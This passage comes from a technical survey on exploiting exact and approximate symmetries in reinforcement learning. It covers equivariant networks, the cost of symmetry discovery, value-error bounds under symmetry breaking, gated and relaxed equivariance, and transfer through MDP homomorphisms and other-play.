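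Their own experiments suggest the opposite. They trained networks to predict the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms, using up to 34 million examples. The error fell as a power of the computing effort, with an exponent of 0.14 for a network without built-in symmetry and 0.17, 0.26 and 0.40 for three networks with it. The gap therefore widens with scale. At these rates, halving the error takes about 130 times the computing effort for the network without built-in symmetry and about six times for the best network with it.

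Encouraging symmetry during training, instead of building it into the network, didn't change the exponent. A symmetry penalty that used five rotated copies of each example took six times as much computing and left the exponent at about 0.14. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained on only 1% of the data for 100 rounds, augmentation stopped the ordinary network from overfitting, but it still fell further behind the network with built-in symmetry as training went on.

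It is less clear that symmetry itself causes the difference. The networks also differ in how many atoms they consider together and in how they represent directions. The best network scaled even better when it represented directions in more detail, although it was exactly equivariant either way. So part of the advantage may come from a richer description of geometry, which a designer could perhaps add without enforcing the symmetry.

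A third position is that symmetry matters when data are scarce and matters less as the dataset grows. *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026), a study of turbulence too fine for a simulation to resolve, supports this. Equivariant networks needed fewer parameters and less data than ordinary networks trained with augmentation. Ordinary networks trained without augmentation nearly matched the augmented ones when trained on the full dataset. According to the study, the datasets typical of its field are too small for the advantage to disappear.

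None of these experiments involve reinforcement learning, where an agent has to collect its own data. Data are scarce on a real robot, which favours building the symmetry in, but plentiful in a fast simulator. But even large pretrained robot policies don't seem to have learned the rotations completely. When Deng and colleagues added their standard pose to a policy with 3.4 billion parameters, its average score for going after the right object rose from 61.0 to 67.1.

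For transfer, coverage of the symmetry group matters more than the amount of data. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports that, in a two-dimensional experiment, augmenting an ordinary network's training data with the whole group closed the gap in task performance, although the network never became exactly equivariant. Training data often cover only some orientations. An equivariant network automatically extends what it has learned to the others, but nothing in an ordinary network's structure makes it do so, and more data from the same orientations would not solve this.

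### The price of discovery

Tran, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetric Linear Bandits with Hidden Symmetry*, show that the saving can vanish when the agent has to find the symmetry itself. They study a bandit, a task with a single repeated decision and no states. An action is a list of d numbers, and the expected reward is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its own unknown weight. A symmetry is a permutation of the positions that leaves the list of weights unchanged. If the symmetry splits 100 positions into two blocks, with equal weights within each block, and the agent knows the blocks, it only has to learn two weights.

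An agent that knows only that two such blocks exist still has regret of at least a constant times d√T after T rounds, as it would without any symmetry. The proof uses lists of weights that are all either +ε or −ε. Each list has two blocks, so knowing that a symmetry exists rules none of them out, and these lists are among the hardest cases for an ordinary agent.

Discovery becomes practical when there are few candidate symmetries. There are about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to split 100 positions into two blocks, but only 99 if each block must consist of neighbouring positions. The number of exploratory rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, and that logarithm is about 69 in the first case and 4.6 in the second. Tran and colleagues' method tries random actions, picks the candidate that fits the rewards best, and uses it from then on. With d₀ blocks, its regret over T rounds grows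 roughly as (d₀T)^(2/3), which is lower than d√T at first but higher in the long run. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two meet after about 20 million rounds for d = 100 positions and d₀ = 15 blocks, so this method is mainly useful when trials are limited.

Their analysis covers one task. With several tasks, the agent can spread the cost of discovery, and deciding whether this is worthwhile takes five numbers:

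- c, the trials needed to learn one task from scratch
- b, the trials needed to solve the base task
- D, the further trials needed to discover the group
- m, the trials needed to find a new task's place in the family
- q, the share of new tasks where transfer fails and the agent has to start from scratch after all

For N new tasks, the agent with discovery needs D + b + N(m + qc) trials and the agent without it needs Nc. Discovery therefore pays if

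N > (D + b) ÷ ((1 − q)c − m).

As an invented example, suppose c and b are both 100,000, D is 300,000 and m is 1,000. Discovery becomes worthwhile at the fifth new task if transfer always works, and at the ninth if it fails half the time.

Starting from scratch is a weak baseline, however. Another agent could spend the same 400,000 trials on ordinary meta-learning and then need, say, 20,000 trials for each new task. Since both agents use the same number of trials before the first new task, discovery saves trials if m + qc is below 20,000. With the numbers above, that holds if transfer fails in at most 19% of new tasks.

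No discovery experiment described so far supplies all five numbers. Nitschke and Talebi's experiment, for example, treats exploration as free, which amounts to setting m to zero. Designers can instead set D to zero if they already know the group, as they often will for rotations and reflections of objects on a table.

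## What happens when a symmetry holds only approximately or only in some places?

Few real tasks satisfy the reward and transition equations exactly. A floor may slope slightly, one motor may be weaker than its mirror image, or an obstacle may stand on one side of a room. An agent can still benefit from an imperfect symmetry, but if its network enforces the symmetry strictly, some errors will remain no matter how much data it collects.

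### How far apart can matched values be?

Suppose that rewards of matched pairs differ by at most ε_R and their transitions by at most ε_P:

|R(s, a) − R(h·s, h·a)| ≤ ε_R

½ Σ |P(s, a, s′) − P(h·s, h·a, h·s′)| ≤ ε_P, with the sum over all s′

The second quantity is the total variation distance, the share of probability that must move to make two distributions equal. Let Δ be the largest gap between Q*(s, a) and Q*(h·s, h·a). The Bellman equation splits this gap into three parts.

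1. The rewards differ by at most ε_R.
2. The next states have different probabilities. At worst, a share ε_P of the probability moves from the best state to the worst. This changes the expected value by ε_P × span V, where span V is the highest V* minus the lowest.
3. The values of matched next states differ by at most Δ.

The last two parts lie one step ahead, so γ multiplies them. Hence Δ ≤ ε_R + γ ε_P span V + γΔ, and solving for Δ gives

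Δ ≤ (ε_R + γ ε_P span V) ÷ (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 20. If ε_R = 0.01 and ε_P = 0.02, the bound on the value error is (0.01 + 0.95 × 0.02 × 20) ÷ 0.05 = 7.8. A mismatch of 1% in rewards and 2% in transitions therefore allows an error of up to 39% of the value range, nearly all of it from the transitions. The same argument works for a fixed policy, so an optimal base policy transferred through such a map loses at most twice as much, 15.6.

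Errors of about this size can occur. Suppose a path earns 1 per step forever. On its mirror image, each step earns 0.99 and has a 2% chance of ending in a ditch, where the rewards stop. With a discount factor of 0.95, the path is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20 and its mirror image is worth 0.99 ÷ (1 − 0.95 × 0.98) = 14.3, a gap of 5.7.

Most mismatches do much less damage than the bound allows. A robot whose foot slips usually ends up near where it was heading, not in the worst state of the task. If the possible next states differ in value by at most 1, the 20 in the calculation becomes 1 and the bound falls to 0.58. The bound also counts the largest mismatch at every step, as Sorg and Singh's bound for soft homomorphisms does. If the agent meets a mismatch only at every tenth step, the bound falls from 7.8 to just under 1. Even a large error in the values is harmless if the same action stays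 best.

### How one obstacle affects distant states

A mismatch in one place can change values far away. Consider a 5-by-5 grid with the origin in the middle and an obstacle at (1, 0), just east of it. The state consists of the agent's position and the goal's. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. In one task the goal is at the eastern edge, (2, 0), and in the other at the northern edge, (0, 2). A quarter turn maps one goal onto the other, but the obstacle is at (1, 0) in both tasks.

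| Start, goal in the east | Steps | Value | Matching start, goal in the north | Steps | Value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4 | 0.729 | (0, 0) | 2 | 0.900 | 0.171 |
| (−1, 0) | 5 | 0.656 | (0, −1) | 3 | 0.810 | 0.154 |
| (−2, 0) | 6 | 0.590 | (0, −2) | 4 | 0.729 | 0.139 |

The transition equation fails at the origin because the obstacle blocks the step toward the eastern goal but not the step toward the northern one. In the other two rows, every step the agent can take obeys the equation. The values in those rows differ only because each Bellman update multiplies the error by 0.9 and copies it to the neighbouring cell.

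A strictly equivariant policy can do much worse than these gaps suggest. Suppose the agent starts at the origin and the goal can be at any of the four edges. An equivariant policy has to rotate its action with the goal, so a deterministic one uses each of the four directions for exactly one goal. Whichever direction it prefers relative to the goal, there is one goal for which it steps east into the obstacle, stays where it is and repeats the step forever. An equivariant policy that chooses actions randomly gets away eventually but wastes time.

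*Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* shows the same effect in a larger grid where the agent sometimes slips. When the goal is rotated by 90 degrees, the largest errors occur where an obstacle doesn't line up with its rotated image, and smaller errors spread outward from there. A strictly equivariant network trained in this grid chose worse moves in some cells.

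### Symmetries that contradict the data and symmetries that leave it

The obstacle contradicts the assumed symmetry, because the agent meets both a situation and its rotated version and needs different actions in them. A wrong symmetry need not cause such contradictions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, distinguish three cases for an input x and a transformation g:

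| Type | Does g·x occur in the data? | Does the right answer transform with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | yes |
| Incorrect | yes | no |
| Extrinsic | no | there is no right answer to compare |

One network can have all three types for different inputs. In the corridor with a reward only at the right end, the reflection is incorrect for an agent that visits every cell. It would be extrinsic for an agent that only acts in cell 4, since that agent would never be in cell 2.

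An incorrect symmetry limits accuracy in a way that more training can't fix. An invariant network gives the same answer for every input in an orbit, so at best it gives the orbit's most common correct answer and gets the other inputs wrong. For example, a half turn changes a printed 6 into a 9. A network that ignores half turns can get only half of the 6s and 9s right, which limits its accuracy on ten equally common digits to 90%. In an experiment by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, such a network reached 92.5% and an ordinary one 96.6%. The invariant network slightly exceeded the limit, probably because a rotated 9 isn't quite a 6 in some fonts.

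The same limit appeared in a robot task. The robot either stacked two objects, which looks the same in a mirror, or pushed a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, which does not. A mirror-equivariant policy can't tell left from right, so it succeeds at the pushing task at most half the time. If a fraction c of the tasks is stacking, the policy's overall success rate can't exceed 0.5 + 0.5c, and the measured rates were close to this limit.

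An extrinsic symmetry forces no such errors, and it can even help. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, Wang, Park and colleagues (2022) trained networks to identify which of eight angles three toy ducks had been rotated by between two pictures. They then distorted the pictures, for instance by tilting the camera, so that rotating a picture produced an image the camera would never show. The equivariant network still beat an ordinary one, especially with little data. It lost when they reversed the direction of the correct rotation in every pair of pictures where the yellow duck stood to the left of the orange one. This made the symmetry incorrect and limited the equivariant network's accuracy to 62.5%, because reversal leaves two of the eight angles unchanged and the network can get the other six right only half the time.

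The benefit carried over to reinforcement learning, where an equivariant version of soft actor-critic beat four alternatives on five simulated robot tasks with a slanted camera. The advantage shrank as the camera was lowered, most of all between 30 and 15 degrees above the table. When images were flipped at random without flipping the correct actions, the equivariant agent could barely learn, while an ordinary one still found a useful policy.

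Extrinsic symmetry plausibly helps because a rotated picture of a drawer, though impossible, has the same edges and corners as a picture of a rotated drawer. A network that must respond consistently to all rotated pictures learns features that also work for real rotations. The duck results support this explanation, because an ordinary network trained with rotated copies of its pictures did nearly as well as the equivariant one.

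Building in a symmetry doesn't always help, because it may remove the easiest clue. Wang, Zhu and colleagues repeated the sorting task with ten shades of grey on the table, the odd-numbered ones on the left and the even-numbered ones on the right. Mirrored images never occur in this task, so the symmetry is extrinsic. An ordinary network could tell left from right directly and succeeded 99.5% of the time. The mirror-equivariant network had to learn which shades belong to which side and succeeded 71.5% of the time.

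### How robots break symmetries

Gravity, joint limits and the arm itself also break symmetries, often in combination. Huang and colleagues measured how much each one hurt their insertion policy's performance at tilted holes, and identified four differences between the vertical hole and a tilted one.

- The policy reads the arm's joint angles, and these change because the arm has to reach the hole in a different pose.
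- The arm yields more or less to a push depending on its pose. At 45 degrees it gave way 1.6 times as easily along the hole's axis.
- Some poses bring a joint close to its limit.
- The load on the hand still pulls straight down instead of along the hole.

The table shows success rates in per cent for trials that started above the hole, after some of these differences were corrected in simulation. The rate was 91% at the vertical hole.

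| Correction | 30° away from the robot | 45° away | 30° sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 44.5 | 53.3 |
| Joint-angle readings | 78.6 | 57.3 | 54.2 |
| Stiffness and damping of the arm | 82.7 | 66.9 | 66.7 |
| Direction of the payload | 81.1 | 67.6 | 74.0 |
| All four differences | 89.3 | 87.5 | 76.5 |

No single correction was enough. For tilts away from the robot, the arm's readings and stiffness accounted for 54% to 60% of the loss, and the loads accounted for 25% to 31%. Joint limits made no difference at these tilts. For sideways tilts, some of the loss came after the policy had released the part, because it relied on gravity to pull the part into place.

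How badly a tilt breaks the symmetry also depends on the policy's design. Another insertion policy doesn't read joint angles, responds equally to pushes from all directions and carries no load. It still succeeded 98% of the time at a sideways tilt of 30 degrees, and did poorly only when the arm reached its joint limits. With the hole tilted 45 degrees toward the robot, it succeeded 24% of the time, and loosening the joint limits in the simulation raised this to 96%.

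A designer can't loosen a real arm's limits, but further training can adapt the policy to them. Using the symmetry as a starting point, Huang and colleagues trained their policy further at the tilted holes, in coordinates fixed to the hole, for a fifth of the original training time. Success on the full task, from picking up the part to releasing it, rose from 12–44% to 73–76% at the three tilts away from the robot. All of these results come from simulation.

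### Switching the symmetry off where it fails

When a symmetry fails only in some parts of a task, an agent can still use it in the rest. The partially equivariant method, published in December 2025, does this with a learned gate.

1. The agent trains two predictors of the next state, one equivariant and one ordinary.
2. It compares their predictions. Where the symmetry holds, both can be right. Next to an obstacle, the equivariant predictor can at best learn the average over all rotated versions of the situation, so the two disagree.
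3. It labels state-action pairs with unusually large disagreement as broken and trains a gate λ(s, a) on these labels.
4. It computes Q = (1 − λ) Q_E + λ Q_N, where Q_E comes from an equivariant network and Q_N from an ordinary one. The gate is either 0 or 1, so one network decides alone.
5. The policy switches between two networks in the same way. Its gate depends only on the state and aims to choose the ordinary network if any action there looks broken.

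Let δ(s, a) be the largest error that the mismatch at one pair can cause in a single Bellman update. The gated values then differ from the true ones by at most

(largest value of (1 − λ) δ over all pairs) ÷ (1 − γ).

This is zero if the gate is 1 at every broken pair. After a false alarm, the agent only needs more data, because it learns that pair without help from the symmetry. Missing an obstacle is worse because it distorts the values. The theorem assumes an ideal gate and doesn't guarantee that the learned one finds every broken pair.

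The main test was a 15-by-15 grid with four rotations and up to 40 obstacles, over 100,000 steps and five random seeds. Without obstacles, the gated agent did as well as the strictly equivariant one. As the number of obstacles increased, the strictly equivariant agent declined much faster than the others, and the gated agent performed best. The gated agent also performed best when half of the obstacles became passable cells with a penalty of 0.5, which breaks the symmetry of the rewards instead of the transitions.

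The gated agent had mixed results on simulated robots. It was clearly best with a four-legged robot and with an arm that had to reach a given position and orientation, where strictly equivariant agents became unstable. It learned fastest with a hopping robot, but ordinary soft actor-critic finished slightly higher. The strictly equivariant agent finished higher with a swimming robot, whose symmetry is almost exact.

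Detecting where the symmetry breaks may matter less than these results suggest. In a simpler reaching task, a constant half-and-half mixture of the two networks did about as well as the learned gate. Choosing the threshold for "unusually large" also requires a rough idea in advance of how common the breaking is. A low threshold worked better in the reaching task and a high one with the four-legged robot. If the symmetry is broken everywhere, as with gravity, the method mostly falls back on the ordinary network and gains little. The gate also can't be relied on in an unseen task until the agent has practised there, because the ordinary predictor has to have seen an obstacle before it can predict a collision.

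### Networks that are only roughly equivariant

A different repair uses a single network and relaxes its constraint everywhere. An ordinary convolution over a group applies the same filter k at every position. *Approximately Equivariant Neural Processes* describes a relaxed version, which blends several filters with weights that depend on the position:

output(u) = Σ f(v) w_l(v) k_l(u⁻¹v), with the sum over all positions v and all filters l

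If the weights w_l are the same at every position, the layer is exactly equivariant. They can vary during training where this fits the data better. *Approximately Equivariant Neural Processes* (2024) also points out that the layer is exactly equivariant if the weights rotate together with the input f. A relaxed network thus behaves like an equivariant network with an extra input that stays fixed when f rotates, like the obstacles in the grid.

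Park, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Equivariance in Reinforcement Learning*, applied networks of this kind to reinforcement learning and defined approximately equivariant MDPs. They also observed that the trained agents coped better with noise at test time. In the obstacle grid, such networks did only slightly better than an ordinary one, and with the arm that had to match a position and orientation, they became unstable or collapsed. These results are weak evidence against the networks because the comparison used a simplified adaptation of Park and colleagues' method. Still, the results fit the idea that relaxing the symmetry everywhere is a poor way to handle symmetry breaking that occurs in only a few places.

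### Reducing reliance on the symmetry during training

An agent can also use a doubtful symmetry early, when it knows little, and drop it later. *Leveraging Partial Symmetry for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) does this for teams of agents. Rotating the whole scene should rotate every agent's best action, but wind or uneven ground breaks this symmetry.

They prove a bound of the same form as the one above, then measure how well the symmetry holds. A simulator runs a step in the original scene and in the rotated one. If x is the rotated result of the original step and y the result of the rotated step, the score is

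D = 1 − ½ ‖x − y‖² ÷ (‖x‖² + ‖y‖²).

In training iteration k, the symmetry has weight D × exp(−βk), where D is 1 for a perfect symmetry and β sets how fast the weight decays. The weight determines how often the agents train on rotated copies of their experience and how strongly a penalty pushes their policies toward equivariance.

The score depends on where the origin is, which is a weakness. If x and y are (0, 0) and (0, 1), D is 0.5, but shifting both points to (10, 0) and (10, 1) raises D to 0.998 without changing the error.

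Yu and colleagues added noise to four team tasks and used ten random seeds. Their symmetry-based additions improved three standard learning methods, although two of these never learned a useful policy in the hardest task. In a task where drones trap poachers, a strictly equivariant network did better than an ordinary one when there was no noise, but worse at a medium noise level. The version with decaying symmetry did best at every noise level. Keeping the symmetry penalty at a fixed weight of 0.5 eventually made the agents worse than using no symmetry at all, so the decay is important.

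They also tested the policies on small real robots that had to swap places without colliding. The robots spent 2.1% of the time within 5 centimetres of one another with the adjustable symmetry and 5.6% without it.

Other work on teams bounds the loss instead of reducing it. *Equivariant Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Multimodal Vehicle-to-Infrastructure Systems* (2026) bounds the loss from using an exactly equivariant policy on real road layouts, which are only roughly symmetric. Agents may also differ from one another, so that exchanging them is no longer an exact symmetry. *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yardim and He, 2025) approximates a game between such agents by a mean-field game, in which each agent responds to the population as a whole instead of to individuals.

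### Learning the corrected symmetry

If a robot's left leg is weaker than its right, the robot may still have an exact symmetry if torques are rescaled when they are moved from one leg to the other. Abreu, Reis and Lau (2023), in *Addressing imperfect symmetry*, let the agent learn these factors while it learns its policy. In one example, rust on a triangular robot with three limbs makes limb 1 need twice the normal torque and limb 2 three times. A rotation by a third of a turn should then multiply the torque by 2 from limb 0 to limb 1, by 3/2 from limb 1 to limb 2, and by 1/3 from limb 2 back to limb 0.

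The designer supplies the transformations for a perfectly symmetric robot. Each entry of the action map is a linear function, m × torque + b, and the agent repeatedly adjusts m and b.

1. It collects a batch of experience with its current policy.
2. For each visited state s, it compares the policy's action in s with its action in the transformed state, and fits m and b to these pairs by least squares.
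3. It moves its stored values of m and b a small step toward the fit. Going once around the three limbs should return the original torque, as 2 × 3/2 × 1/3 = 1 does, and the step is smaller if the stored maps violate this.
4. It improves the policy by PPO, with an extra loss that pulls the action in the transformed state toward the one the current map predicts.

The policy and the symmetry therefore correct each other. The loss skips states that are almost their own mirror image, such as the middle of the corridor, where a symmetric policy would have to stand still. It also does not change an action if the transformed state already has the better action.

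Abreu and colleagues tested this method on a simulated four-legged robot with eight symmetries, counting the identity. They compared it with ordinary PPO and with two losses that keep the symmetry fixed. The method recovered from large disturbances and matched or outperformed the alternatives in most scenarios. Some tests hid part of the goals during training, so the robot had to walk in directions it had never practised, which is close to transfer to an unseen task.

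The method can represent a rusty joint, but not an obstacle or a slope, because m and b are the same in every state. It also fits the symmetry to the policy's behaviour instead of to the robot's movements, so a robot that limps because of poor training can look like one with a weak leg, at least for a while. In directions the robot has never tried, the policy's behaviour comes mostly from the symmetry loss, so it is not independent evidence that the symmetry is right. The robot can compensate for a weak leg in those directions only if it has learned the right m and b from directions it did try.

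## What can transfer when the tasks do not share one group?

An approximate symmetry still assumes that one group relates all the tasks. In many task families no group does, even approximately, as with pressing a button and closing a drawer. An agent can still reuse some of what it has learned, but how much depends on what the tasks have in common.

### One policy for each orbit

Liu, Xu and colleagues (a different team from the one behind MIRROR) keep one policy for each of their four orbits: drawers, buttons, plates and goals. Their method, COVERS, is designed for tasks that arrive one after another without orbit labels, where a new type may appear at any time. The designer supplies the group (the identity, a half turn of the table and two reflections), so COVERS only has to sort the tasks into orbits.

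Each policy has its own equivariant network and a store of observations from the beginnings of episodes. At fixed intervals, COVERS takes these steps:

1. It runs the current policy for 1,000 steps and keeps the first four frames of each episode. Later frames depend on what the policy did, so they are a poor guide to the task.
2. For every stored policy, it passes the new frames and that policy's stored frames through the policy's network, and extracts features that are invariant under the group. A drawer on the left and its mirror image on the right give the same features.
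3. It computes the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of features, here the average distance moved in the cheapest matching. If the stored features were the numbers 1 and 2 and the new ones 1.5 and 2.5, the distance would be 0.5.
4. If the smallest distance is at most 1, it switches to that policy and adds the new frames to its store. Otherwise it starts a new policy.
5. It trains the chosen policy on the recent episodes.

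One weakness is that each distance comes from a different network, yet the same threshold applies to all of them. A network whose features happen to be small makes every task look close.

The table shows success rates in per cent at the end of training, averaged over the four orbits and five runs.

| | Ordinary network | Equivariant network |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for all tasks | 10 | 22 |
| Separate policies, assigned by distance | 60 | 91 |

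Dividing the tasks helped more than the symmetry did. The best earlier method for learning tasks in sequence reached 44%. These rates come from the sixteen tasks that the robot practised. Equivariance should let a policy work in a mirrored position that the robot has never seen, but the experiment did not test this on a held-out position.

A wrong assignment makes the robot run the wrong policy and then train it on the wrong task. On average, these errors lowered the success rate only slightly from the 93% reached with true labels. For drawer closing, however, success fell from 98% with true labels to 82% without them. Most of the wrong assignments came early, before the networks had learned useful features.

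The rate also depended on the threshold. It was 92% to 95% at thresholds from 0.8 to 1.2 and 86% at 1.4. At 0.6 it was 74%, presumably because COVERS kept creating new policies for tasks it had already encountered.

The method also depends on a camera directly above the table. Random shifts of up to one centimetre lowered the average to 80%, and shifts of up to five centimetres lowered it to 59%. Button pressing fell the most, to 8%. On a real arm, without further training, the policies succeeded in 92% of attempts at reaching, 65% at drawers, 60% at buttons and 45% at plates. Liu, Xu and colleagues did not test a mixture in which some tasks have symmetric counterparts and others have none.

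### New rewards in a familiar world

When tasks share only their dynamics, the agent can't transfer its policy, but it can keep what it has learned about transitions.

Wolfe and Barto (2006), in *Decision Tree Methods for Finding Reusable MDP Homomorphisms*, look for homomorphisms that don't depend on a particular reward. In place of the reward they use an output function y, which picks out the aspect of the situation that could matter, such as a robot's location. The reward equation becomes

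y′(f(s), gₛ(a)) = y(s, a),

and the transition equation stays as it was. The abstract model then serves every task whose reward depends only on the output.

An output that supports more tasks generally needs a larger model. In the corridor, if the output is the cell that the agent enters, no two cells merge, and the model works for tasks with a reward at the left end, the right end or both. If the output only records whether the step enters an end cell, cells 2 and 4 merge, but the model no longer works for a task with a reward at one end only.

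Wolfe and Barto learn the model with a decision tree, which sorts states by one feature at a time. The tree grows until its groups predict both the output and the group of the next state. They tested this method on an unreliable binary counter with ten digits, which has 1,024 states. The output was the third and fourth digits from the right. The agent did ten tasks in a row, with 5,000 steps per task, and the goal of each was a particular setting of those two digits.

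In 99 of 100 runs, the tree found the smallest correct model, which has 16 states. Performance dipped at the start of the first three or four tasks while the model grew, and after that the agent reused the model unchanged. In the remaining run, the model grew to 80 states. Wolfe and Barto warn that if the tree includes the tenth digit by mistake, it then has to predict that digit, which requires the ninth digit, and so on.

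They compared the tree with UTree, an older method that groups states by value and had to start again for every task. On the counter, UTree did about as well and found slightly smaller models. It did worse at moving one of three blocks to a given position, because the hardest tasks gave rewards too rarely for UTree to learn much from them, while transitions are informative at every step.

In a new task the agent must still learn which outputs earn a reward. It also needs new values and a new policy, but it can compute these by planning in the abstract model, without further trials. Wolfe and Barto leave the choice of output to the designer. They would prefer an agent that sees many tasks and derives a few outputs that support most future tasks.

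Sonmez and colleagues use only the symmetry of the dynamics, which the designer specifies. To predict how a car moves, their model first shifts the car to the origin and turns it to a fixed heading, then predicts the next state, then moves the prediction back. This again uses the standard pose, but for a world model instead of a policy. A scene with two cars and two parking spots takes 24 numbers to describe, but only the forward and sideways speeds of each car, four numbers in total, affect the motion.

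With a small network, this model predicted recorded data better than an ordinary model. With two hidden layers, the ordinary model learned more slowly but caught up, and with three it overtook the symmetric model. On a robot arm with two joints, the symmetric model was slightly better at every network size. Sonmez and colleagues measured only prediction errors, averaged over four runs, so the effect on a policy is unknown.

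### Reusing an abstraction of an old task

Stacking two pucks and stacking three pucks have different rewards and objects, but an agent that can build a stack of two is already partway to a stack of three. *Online Abstraction with MDP Homomorphisms for Deep Learning* (Biza and Platt, 2019) uses this by treating the states of an old task's abstract MDP as goals the agent can choose to reach in a new task.

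The method applies partition refinement to recorded data. The agent sees a 112-by-112-pixel image and acts by choosing a pixel, which gives 12,544 actions. A neural network learns to assign each state-action pair to a block. The task of stacking two pucks has only three abstract states: no puck in the hand, one puck in the hand, and the finished stack.

In the new task, the agent gets an option for reaching each abstract state from the old task. It then learns which options bring it closer to the new goal. The table shows the number of steps, averaged over ten runs, before the agent succeeded in 80% of episodes, for four of the ten pairs of tasks.

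| Old task → new task | Old abstraction | From scratch | Old network weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack of two → stack of three | 2,558 | 5,335 | 10,174 |
| Stack of three → stairs | 1,952 | 4,061 | 5,303 |
| Stairs → pucks touching | 3,996 | 3,394 | 4,856 |
| Pucks touching → stairs | 3,310 | 4,061 | 2,918 |

The abstraction had the lowest average episode count in seven of the ten pairs. These counts exclude the 15,000 episodes on the old task that the agent used to build the abstraction. Copying the old network's weights sometimes worked worse than starting from scratch because the agent kept completing the old task, stacking two pucks, then lifting the top one and putting it back.

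The method assumes deterministic transitions, and a single wrong prediction among the 12,544 actions can put a state into the wrong block. Each round of refinement also trains on the errors of the previous one. Because of these errors, the abstractions for stairs and touching pucks were poor, though they often still helped.

Biza and Platt's method works with a finite set of actions. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient*, extended the definition to continuous ones. The sum in the transition equation becomes a condition on every (measurable) set B of abstract states:

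P′(f(s), gₛ(a), B) = P(s, a, all states that f maps into B)

They proved that optimal values still match and built an agent that learns the maps f and gₛ together with its policy. The maps place two states close together if their rewards and predicted next states are similar. On a pendulum, the agent learned by itself to treat mirror-image situations alike. It matched or beat standard methods across many simulated control tasks.

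Its transfer results were less impressive. When Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues moved the policy, value functions and maps to another task with the same body after 500,000 steps, the agent did about as well as the other methods. They ran this test only to check that their approach does not hinder transfer. A gain would have been surprising because the maps depend on the old reward, and a new reward may require the agent to distinguish states that the old one let it merge.

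Newer work loosens the conditions on the abstraction. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) defines a class of abstractions for hierarchical agents that includes every MDP homomorphism, and proves that some abstractions in the class have no matching homomorphism. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses transfer more directly. It writes the reward as a weighted sum of outcomes and gives conditions under which the abstract MDP of one task is the best possible starting point for another. One condition is that the outcome weights are the same in both tasks, which resembles Wolfe and Barto's requirement that the reward depend only on the output.

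### Symmetries that preserve only the return

Cooperating agents have to deal with partners they have never trained with. Independently trained teams fail to coordinate with each other because each settles on one of several equivalent conventions, as when one person offers a handshake and the other a fist bump. Other-play reduces the problem by applying a randomly chosen symmetry to the partner's policy during training, so that the agent can't rely on an arbitrary convention. Designers usually have to supply the symmetries.

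In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) let agents learn the symmetries and also widen the definition of a symmetry. They consider policies that choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q ÷ α), where Q is the action's value given what the agent has seen and α controls how much the agent explores, and take the set of these policies with the highest return. An expected return symmetry is a relabelling of observations and actions that turns every policy in this set into another policy in it.

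Such a symmetry need not preserve the reward or the transitions of any single step. Suppose two agents get a reward of 1 immediately if both choose action 0, and the same reward one step later if both choose action 1. Without discounting, swapping the two actions turns one good convention into the other, although their rewards and transitions differ. Joosten's hidden symmetries are similar. The definition includes exploration because a policy that takes all bad actions equally often would be unaffected by swapping two of them, so any such swap would count as a symmetry.

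In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, an agent learns the symmetries like this:

1. It trains six policies from different random starts and then keeps them fixed.
2. It picks two actions to swap. A neural network learns to relabel the observations so that the transformed policies still get a high return. The return is the only signal, so the agent needs no model of the game.
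3. It repeats this for 64 of the 190 possible swaps and keeps the 11 best transformations.
4. A second round adds two terms to the training. Combining a transformation with others should preserve the return, and applying it twice should restore the original observation.
5. The agent trains its final policy by other-play with the 11 transformations from the second round.

The highest possible score in Hanabi is 25. The table shows average scores for groups of five independently trained agents.

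| Training | Score with itself | Score with the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| No symmetry | 24.0 | 4.0 |
| Other-play with the 120 permutations of the card colours | 23.8 | 8.6 |
| Other-play with 11 learned transformations | 23.7 | 21.6 |

The learned transformations probably do better because many conventions, such as which hint tells the partner to play a particular card, have nothing to do with colour. These transformations form a group only roughly. Policies not used in the learning scored 23.3 after one transformation and 20.9 after three in a row, compared with about 24 for untransformed policies. Discovery also took a lot of play, at 2.25 billion steps per transformation.

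In Overcooked V2, a cooking game, the average score with unfamiliar partners rose from 6.7 to 15.8, but the score with an agent's own copy fell from 162 to 28. The result is weaker than it looks, since the gap between the two scores narrowed mainly because the agents got worse at playing with their own copies.

For a single agent, a new partner changes the task, because the partner's moves are part of the transitions. But the game and its rewards stay the same, and the agent only has to cope with other good ways of playing it. Other-play also trains one policy that works tolerably with all the transformations, whereas the transfer rule would identify which one applies to a new partner and map a policy accordingly.

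Extending the definition to a new task would be difficult because the map would have to turn optimal policies of the old task into optimal policies of the new one, which the agent doesn't have. Condition (10) in Nitschke and Talebi's theorem has the same problem. An agent could instead search for a map by trying out transformed policies in the new task, but this would use up the trials that transfer is meant to save. Muglich and colleagues leave single-agent tasks to future work.

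### One-way processes

Every element of a group has an inverse, so a group can't describe actions that can't be undone. *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (2023) describes an agent that moves around a ring and can eat a piece of food on reaching it. Moving left undoes moving right, but no action restores the food. The agent's actions therefore form a monoid, a set of transformations that contains the identity and allows composition but does not require inverses. The world has two layers, the ring with food and the ring without it. Movement within each layer is reversible, but eating takes the agent permanently from the first layer to the second.

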